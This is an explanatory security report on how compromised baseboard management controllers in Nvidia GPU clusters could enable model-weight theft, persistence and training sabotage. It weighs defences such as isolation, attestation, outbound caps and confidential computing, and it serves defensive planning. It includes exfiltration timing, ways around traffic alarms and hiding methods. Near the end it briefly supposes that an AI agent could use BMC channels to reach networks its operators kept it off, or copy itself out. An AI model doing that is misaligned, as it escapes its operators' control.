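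An owner who watches Nvidia's bulletins can still miss some fixes. Nvidia's firmware release notes list the DGX-2's fix for the AMI flaw CVE-2023-37293 and the DGX A100's fixes for the two July 2023 flaws, but its index of bulletins does not. The release notes can also be too vague for an owner to judge whether an update is urgent. For the BMC in July 2026, Nvidia lists a minor memory leak, better performance and improved stability.

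The descriptions of individual flaws usually give the affected service and the possible damage in one or two sentences, but rarely the faulty function or the request that triggers it. Leaving out these details makes an attacker's work slightly harder, although anyone with the old and new firmware can compare them to find what changed. It hurts defenders more, because they can't write a rule to detect the attack or search old logs for signs of it.

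The BMC and HMC bulletins also don't give owners a way to tell whether someone has already exploited a flaw in their systems. CISA's assessments don't either, because few companies monitor these controllers.

### Patch immediately, or isolate and wait

Companies that train large models have a reason to delay firmware updates. A training run can last for months and use thousands of servers at once, and every update requires the servers to stop. The companies can instead keep attackers off the management network and install the firmware when the run ends.

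Isolation protects against flaws that nobody has disclosed yet, which no patch can do. It was also the main protection available during the three to fourteen months when some DGX owners had no fix. And it carries no risk of a failed update, which Nvidia warns can make a component unusable. If one server in a thousand fails to come back after an update, a cluster of 5,000 servers loses five, and the owner may need replacement parts.

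But stopping for the update takes up little of a cluster's time. At two hours per server, an owner who updates 1,000 servers in groups of fifty needs about 40 hours, with 95% of the servers working at any time. If the training job can't run with servers missing, the owner could save its progress and update all the servers at once. Two hours is about 0.1% of a 90-day run. If problems stretched the stop to a full day, it would take up about 1%.

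Isolation also doesn't stop an attacker who takes over an administrator's workstation or software such as NICo, or one who attacks from the host. On the DGX H100, the settings that restrict the host's access to the BMC came in firmware updates, so an owner who never updates can't isolate the BMC properly.

Nvidia's OSR team recommends that companies both put BMCs on isolated networks and "patch aggressively". It doesn't suggest that either measure can replace the other, and it gives no patching deadline or exception for long training runs. CISA's three-week deadline for the exploited MegaRAC flaw is a rough guide to what "aggressively" might mean.

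Nvidia's advice is right for flaws that an attacker can exploit over the network without a login, such as CVE-2023-25528. An owner who has isolated the BMCs well can reasonably take a few days to test the new firmware on a handful of servers, but shouldn't wait months for a run to end. If attackers are already using the flaw, even a few days may be too long.

Waiting is easier to justify for the HMC flaws, because an attacker must control the BMC first and the fix requires restarting the whole server. If the BMCs are up to date and isolated, delaying the HMC update until the next planned downtime adds little risk.

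Companies that rent out whole servers need to update sooner, because their customers control the hosts. For example, exploiting CVE-2024-0141, which HGX release 1.6.0 also fixes, requires only a tenant's access to a GPU, according to the UAE Cyber Security Council. These companies can also update more easily than a laboratory in the middle of a training run, because every server is empty for a while between customers.

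## What a compromised controller would mean for model weights

A BMC normally can't read model weights directly, so an attacker who takes one over still has to go through the host or use passwords and keys stored there. The difficulty depends mostly on how the owner has set up the host. Sabotage is easier, because a BMC can stop or slow a training run without access to the weights.

### Where the weights are during training

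A large model doesn't fit on one GPU, so training software splits it into pieces called shards and spreads them over many GPUs. For example, the weights of a model with one trillion parameters take up 2 TB at two bytes per parameter. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of the security of Nvidia's GPUs, used a server with eight H100 GPUs. Each GPU has 80 GB of memory, for a total of 640 GB. One such server can hold at most 32% of the weights, so the weights alone need at least four servers. Training needs far more memory because the GPUs also store gradients and the optimizer's running averages. A common setup uses about 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 TB in total, which requires at least 25 servers.

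Parts of the model also pass through the host's memory, for example when a job starts or saves its progress. Some training software keeps part of the optimizer's data there throughout the run to free up GPU memory.

Complete copies of the model are usually checkpoints on shared storage. Training software saves them regularly so that the run can continue after a crash. Hosts have to read checkpoints when they restart, so each host typically has a storage credential or a direct connection to the storage. An attacker who controls a single host may therefore be able to read the whole model, even though that host's GPUs hold less than a third of it. Owners can limit the loss by letting each host read only its own shards, but that makes it harder to restart a run on different servers.

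### Getting from the BMC to the weights

The host's processors reach GPU memory over PCIe, the bus that connects the server's main components. The BMC connects to the GPU board through the HMC, and this connection carries sensor readings, commands and firmware. Nvidia's BMC manuals don't list copying GPU memory as a function. It isn't publicly known whether an HMC administrator could do it.

Some BMCs can read the host's memory. Moore explains that on HPE's iLO4, a 16 MB window of host memory appears among the controller's own memory addresses. The controller can read and change it without a login or any software on the host, and the operating system can't detect this. In 2019 researchers used the window to recover the encryption keys of the destructive malware NotPetya from a locked host. Other researchers demonstrated similar access from Dell's iDRAC the same year.

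Reading host memory is harder on the ASPEED chips that many other BMCs use. The attacker has to clear the chip's protection settings, configure the BMC to start its own transfers over PCIe, and restart the host. The host can still block the transfers with its IOMMU, which limits the memory each device can reach. Moore considers the attack even harder on a server with the newer AST2600. His chart of attack steps covers seven platforms but no DGX, so it isn't clear whether a DGX's BMC could read host memory.

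On a DGX, the better-tested way to reach the weights is to take over the host, as OSR did through the remote console and the startup firmware's flash chip. The attacker then needs no further flaw because, according to Gu and colleagues, an administrator on the host can freely read and change GPU memory over PCIe unless confidential computing is on.

An attacker on the BMC can also wait for credentials. If an administrator opens a KVM session and types the host's root password, the keystrokes pass through the BMC. Waiting is slower than forcing a restart but much less conspicuous.

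### How long it takes to copy the model

Sending the 2 TB (16 trillion bits) out through the BMC's network port, which typically runs at 1 Gb/s, would take an attacker 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

That is a minimum, because network protocols add overhead and a BMC's processor may not keep up with its port. The data also has to get from the host to the BMC, often over an internal USB 2.0 link with a top speed of 480 Mb/s. At that speed, the copy takes at least 9.3 hours.

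An attacker can shorten the transfer by compressing the model. Rounding each weight to four bits reduces the 2 TB to 0.5 TB and usually leaves a model that still works well.

| Outgoing speed | 2 TB | 0.5 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Gb/s | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 1 Gb/s | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 Mb/s | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 Mb/s | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 Mb/s | 185 days | 46 days |

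Theft through the management port should be easy to notice if someone measures the traffic. A BMC normally sends out sensor readings, log entries and occasional KVM images. Its largest transfers, firmware packages and disk images, are mostly incoming. An owner could set an alarm at 10 GB of outgoing data per BMC per day, and an attacker who stayed below that limit on one BMC would need at least 200 days to send the full 2 TB. The owner should measure traffic at the network switch, because a compromised BMC could falsify its own traffic figures. The alarm also has to cover the total across all BMCs, since an attacker who controls fifty of them could send a fiftieth of the model through each.

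But an attacker who controls the host has little reason to use the BMC's slow port. GPU servers have much faster network connections for training data, and copying the whole model out at 100 Gb/s takes under three minutes. The BMC is therefore more useful for breaking into the server than for extracting the weights.

The exception is a cluster whose main network has no route to the outside but whose management network does, perhaps so that administrators can work from home or a supplier can provide support. In that case, the BMC connects the two networks, and the weights could leave through the management network, which nobody expected to carry valuable data, so a limit on outgoing traffic has to cover both.

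### Limits on outgoing traffic

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the think tank RAND (2024) defined five security levels for AI companies, from SL1 (protection against amateurs) to SL5 (protection against the top-priority operations of the most capable states). Hardware that limits the rate of outgoing data first appears at SL4. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

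The trillion-parameter example suggests why they disagreed. To make the theft of 2 TB take a year, the owner has to limit all outgoing traffic to about 0.5 Mb/s. At roughly four bytes per token, that allows 16,000 tokens of model output per second, which is probably enough for a research group but is too little for a popular chatbot. The limit might have to be even tighter, because a thief who compressed the weights to four bits each could take them in three months.

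Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) avoid part of this conflict in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from a nonprofit task force, because their network is for internal research and has no outside connections. They put the systems that handle weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated zones with a physical cap on outgoing data. To stay under the cap, a laboratory could remove the model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. Larger transfers must go on encrypted physical media. They leave the size of the cap open and acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the output people need.

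The main attraction of a hardware cap is that it works even if nobody notices the theft. It also works whether the attacker came in through a BMC, a stolen password or an employee, as long as every cable out of the enclave has a cap, including the one from the BMCs.

### Secure Boot and disk encryption

Secure Boot gives little protection on its own, since OSR turned it off from the BMC. On Dell servers, according to Moore, iDRAC presents virtual disks to the host at startup, and the host runs code from them before the operating system loads. Dell designed this for its setup tools, but an attacker who controls iDRAC could run code on the host the same way.

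The protection disk encryption provides depends on how the server gets its key. Typing a passphrase into every server isn't practical in a large cluster, and a compromised BMC could record one typed over KVM. Many servers therefore store the key in a TPM, a security chip that can release it automatically. The TPM can be set to release the key only if measurements, which are cryptographic fingerprints of the software and settings the host started with, match expected values.

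If the owner includes Secure Boot's status and the boot parameters in those measurements, both of OSR's changes would stop the TPM from releasing the key, so the server would run but the attacker couldn't read its disk. If the owner leaves them out, the TPM may still release the key and unlock the disk for the attacker.

Encryption also protects less once the server is running, because the key is then in the host's memory. The NotPetya demonstration shows that a BMC with access to host memory can extract keys from a locked machine. Checkpoints on shared storage have the same weakness because the training software has to decrypt them to use them. An attacker with full control of the host can usually get the decrypted weights or the key.

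### Remote attestation

Remote attestation lets another computer check what software a server started with. The checking computer sends a random number, and the server's TPM signs it together with measurements of that software. A hostile BMC could block this signed report but not forge it, and the random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old one.

Attestation protects weights only if access to them depends on the result. For example, the key server could withhold the storage key from any host that fails the check or doesn't respond. An attacker who used the BMC to boot a different operating system then couldn't open the checkpoints. If a failed check only creates a log entry, the attacker may have copied the weights before anyone reads it.

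Attestation can also miss an attack on a host that started normally. If an administrator leaves a root session open on the console, someone using KVM can type commands into it without changing the startup measurements. The host's report doesn't normally cover the BMC's firmware, so the owner needs a separate signed report from the BMC's own security chip.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is the most promising of these defenses because it is meant to work even if an attacker controls the host. Nvidia has published few details of its version, so Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed how it works on the H100. Their paper first appeared as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*.

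The training or inference job runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host's processor encrypts with a key that the host's own software can't obtain. The GPU then joins the protected area:

1. The GPU checks Nvidia's signatures on its firmware as it starts.
2. The driver in the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret, from which they derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic.
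3. The GPU blocks the host's access to a protected region of GPU memory and to most of its control registers.
4. The GPU signs a report on its firmware and configuration. Software in the virtual machine compares up to 64 measurements in the report with reference values from Nvidia.
5. If everything matches, the job sends its data. The sender encrypts it before it crosses PCIe, and the receiver decrypts it inside protected memory.

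The GPU's proof of identity ultimately depends on a key burned into the chip during manufacturing. Only a security processor inside the GPU can use that key.

The BMC is outside the trusted boundary. The paper's threat model assumes an attacker can change GPU settings through the BMC, replace the GPU's startup firmware and detach the GPU. If the design works, an attacker who controls the BMC can do all of this and still not read the weights. Malicious firmware would fail the signature check, and old or unexpected firmware should show up in the attestation report.

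Gu and colleagues don't mention the HMC, but it is probably outside the boundary too, because the GPU checks its own firmware and doesn't expose its identity key. The security chip that often sits beside the GPU matters more. An Nvidia engineer described it on the company's forum as the first link in the chain of trust, although the GPU's built-in startup code checks the same firmware again.

Gu and colleagues tested the block on control registers by reading all 4.2 million positions in the H100's main register space from the host. In normal mode, 7.94% returned a nonzero value. With confidential computing on, only 1,042 positions did, about 0.02%. Nvidia hasn't documented what most of those 1,042 positions do, and the researchers asked it to. The scan used the host's PCIe connection, so it doesn't show what the HMC can read over its own connection.

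They also found that the host can see details of the commands that the driver sends to the GPU, and can sometimes infer the size of a transfer from how long it takes. An attacker might also be able to reorder, repeat or drop some commands. None of these weaknesses exposes the weights. The researchers couldn't determine how well Nvidia's closed-source CUDA software protects its part of the traffic, which is a significant gap because AI software relies on CUDA.

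A large model needs many GPUs, but the study used one at a time because the test machine didn't support confidential computing across several. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that on Blackwell the protection also covers the NVLink connections between GPUs, so the weights stay protected in the virtual machine's memory, on PCIe, in GPU memory and on NVLink.

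### What confidential computing leaves open

An attacker with BMC access could try to turn off confidential computing. The setting can be stored on a chip attached to the GPU and takes effect after the next reset. The GPU's report would then no longer match the expected one. A job that requires a valid report would not start, causing an outage, but a job that falls back to normal mode would load the weights where the host can read them.

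The protection also depends on the host's processor. Thiergart and colleagues note that even Blackwell relies on the processor to isolate memory and verify code, and they want future accelerators to do both themselves. Gu and colleagues cite twelve papers on weaknesses in AMD's and Intel's confidential virtual machines. The usual fix is new processor firmware. Many servers receive it through the BMC, so a hostile BMC could block it. The processor's own signed report should show the old version, so the owner has to make sure the checking software rejects outdated versions.

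Commercial confidential computing products also leave some physical attacks out of their threat models, and they don't protect against someone with a valid login inside the virtual machine. In 2024, RAND said the technology was not yet ready for production, although its experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step. Confidential computing is now the best available defense against a compromised BMC, but only if owners turn it on and enforce the checks.

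### Staying after the cleanup

A BMC keeps its firmware, settings and accounts when the owner reinstalls the operating system. An intruder who has lost access to the host can therefore use the BMC to get back in, for example by repeating the original attack on the fresh system.

Signed firmware makes this harder but doesn't rule it out. Moore describes a BMC from an unnamed manufacturer that restores its settings from a backup file without checking who made the file. An attacker can hide a program in the backup, and the BMC runs it as root at every boot. The firmware doesn't change, so it still passes a signature check, and a reset doesn't remove the program. Moore's team confirmed this on about four generations of hardware.

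An intruder may also reach the BMC from the host and use it mainly to hide. ASPEED's older AST2400 and AST2500 chips shipped with internal connections that let anyone with root access on the host read and change all of the BMC's memory. The BMC's firmware can switch these connections off. Researchers disclosed the problem in January 2019 as CVE-2019-6260, but affected products kept shipping for years.

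When a company rents out whole servers, one customer could leave the BMC compromised for the next, whose weights may be worth far more. Between customers, as well as wiping the disks, the company has to rewrite the BMC's firmware by a method that doesn't rely on the BMC itself, and clear the BMC's settings and accounts.

### Stopping, slowing or altering a training run

A BMC can restart its server at any time, and in a large training run one restart affects all the other servers. Suppose a run uses 1,000 eight-GPU servers and saves a checkpoint every hour. A crash at a random moment loses half an hour of work on average, or 4,000 GPU-hours, plus restart time. If an attacker restarts a server every 50 minutes, the run never reaches its next checkpoint. The operators would soon remove a server that kept failing, but an attacker who controls many BMCs could restart a different server each time.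 Many of these failures would look like ordinary hardware faults.

A subtler attack would be to slow a server down. Moore found that BMCs from six manufacturers accept a command that writes to control registers in the host's AMD processors and can change settings including limits on power, clock speed and memory speed. According to the firmware's tables, an ordinary user account can send this command. Servers in a training run usually wait for each other after every step, so one slow server can hold up the rest. The effect would be small if the GPUs do nearly all the work and the host's processors have spare capacity.

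An attacker could also damage a server permanently by interrupting a firmware update or, if the signature checks fail, installing firmware that doesn't start. The owner may be able to repair the server by replacing a chip or a board, but repairing hundreds would take weeks and use up spare parts. None of the defenses in the preceding sections prevents this. Gu and colleagues state that confidential computing doesn't cover availability.

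Altering a model's weights requires access to the host, as stealing them does, but may not require access to the whole model. Training software commonly averages updates from many groups of GPUs, so false updates from one server can affect every copy of the model. Crude changes would probably cause a sudden, visible drop in performance. Adding a hidden behavior that survives the rest of training is much harder and requires detailed knowledge of the run. For most attackers, changing the training data or code would be simpler than changing weights in memory, and compromising a BMC is only one of several ways to gain access to that data or code.

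### What the security recommendations cover

RAND's main recommendations address hardware and isolation in general more than particular controllers. SL1 calls for devices with a hardware root of trust, and SL3 for frequent comparisons of systems with a known good configuration. At SL4, the hardware in devices on the company's network has to pass a source-code audit. That requirement would be easier to meet with OpenBMC than with AMI's closed firmware, which an owner would have trouble auditing unless AMI provided the code. SL5 adds a completely isolated network for stored weights and formal verification of key hardware, which means a mathematical proof that it behaves as specified. RAND considered SL5 unachievable in 2024. IFP, another US think tank, later published a proposal by members of the RAND team for a national effort to reach it.

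The 2026 draft standard recommends that GPUs accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, even if an attacker has full control of the host, and that they prove to other computers what they are running. Thiergart and colleagues explain that firmware implements the other protections, so anyone who can change it can turn them off. The standard also recommends that laboratories test a sample before accepting a delivery.

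The same reasoning applies to BMCs, but the draft doesn't mention BMCs or management networks. The omission is weak evidence that the task force considers them unimportant, since this version covers only measures that take years to prepare and leaves many others to existing government standards. But it leaves unclear whether the strictest rules cover BMCs. Those rules apply to systems with direct access to the weights, which a BMC nominally lacks but can often obtain by taking over the host. The next version should state that BMCs, HMCs and the software that manages them belong inside the enclave and have to follow its rules.

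The laboratories' public commitments show little of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says some developers commit to protecting weights against cybercrime groups and insiders, which roughly matches RAND's SL3, while others have made no public security commitments. It also warns that AI data centers may not withstand the most capable attackers. A developer that promises to stop a certain kind of attacker still leaves its engineers to decide how to handle BMC firmware, and outsiders can't check what they do. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft SL5 standard, but the document says their contributions don't imply endorsement.

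*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests hardware built specifically to keep custody of weights, for national security uses where today's confidential computing isn't enough. It argues that such hardware could greatly reduce the attack surface. If the device released only the model's output, an attacker who took over the host through the BMC would find no weights there. No such device exists yet, so laboratories still have to protect the servers they already own.

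### BMCs compared with stolen credentials and insiders

The best argument for treating BMCs as a leading route to weights is that a compromised BMC can undermine defenses designed to limit what people do. At SL3, for example, RAND recommends letting staff use weights only through software that makes copying difficult, requiring several people to approve sensitive actions, and using anomaly detection to catch misuse. These controls normally run on the host or depend on it, so an attacker who takes over the host through the BMC can bypass or disable them.

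BMC flaws also suit well-funded attackers. RAND expects states to have many undisclosed vulnerabilities and to reuse them across operations. A flaw in MegaRAC or OpenBMC would work against many companies, and within a GPU cluster it would probably work on every server of the same model. Security software on the host can't detect the attack. These advantages could justify investing heavily in finding such flaws, and Moore's results suggest the cost of finding them has fallen.

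Stealing model weights is much simpler with valid credentials or an insider's help than through a compromised BMC. Someone with a valid login to the checkpoint storage can copy the complete model without touching a GPU server. Copying a checkpoint may also look like normal work, while an unexpected restart during a training run does not. Experts told RAND that insiders are a significant source of risk and deserve substantial effort to counter. Even an attack through a BMC often begins with a stolen credential, because the attacker must first get onto the management network.

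Known cases also support this view. RAND counted one, arguably two, leading models that had leaked irreversibly by 2024, from Meta and Mistral. In both cases, the company had deliberately shared the model with outsiders, and someone passed it on. Moore's examples of real attacks on BMCs include ransomware and the disk-wiping iLOBleed malware, but no theft of weights. This evidence is limited, since a careful thief who used a BMC might never be discovered, and RAND's experts said most operations by the best-resourced states never become public.

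For most laboratories today, stolen credentials and insiders are probably a greater danger to model weights than BMC vulnerabilities, because they give more direct access to complete copies and more people can exploit them. BMCs are a greater concern at companies that rent out whole servers, because every customer starts with access to a host. They also matter more as a laboratory improves its other defenses, because an attacker who can no longer steal a useful login or bribe an employee will look for a way around the login system, such as an unpatched BMC.

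An AI agent with root access on a host could use the internal channels to the BMC just as a human tenant could, and might reach a network that its operators meant to keep it off. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out of the laboratory as a kind of insider, although their draft has no specific measures against it yet.

The two risks also overlap in the people a laboratory has to trust. Some of RAND's experts wanted to reduce the number of people with authorized access to weights to the low tens. If a laboratory authorizes only 30 people but also gives 200 technicians administrator logins to the BMCs, any of those technicians may be able to obtain the weights unless confidential computing or strict attestation protects them from the host. Without that protection, the number of people the laboratory has to trust is closer to 230.
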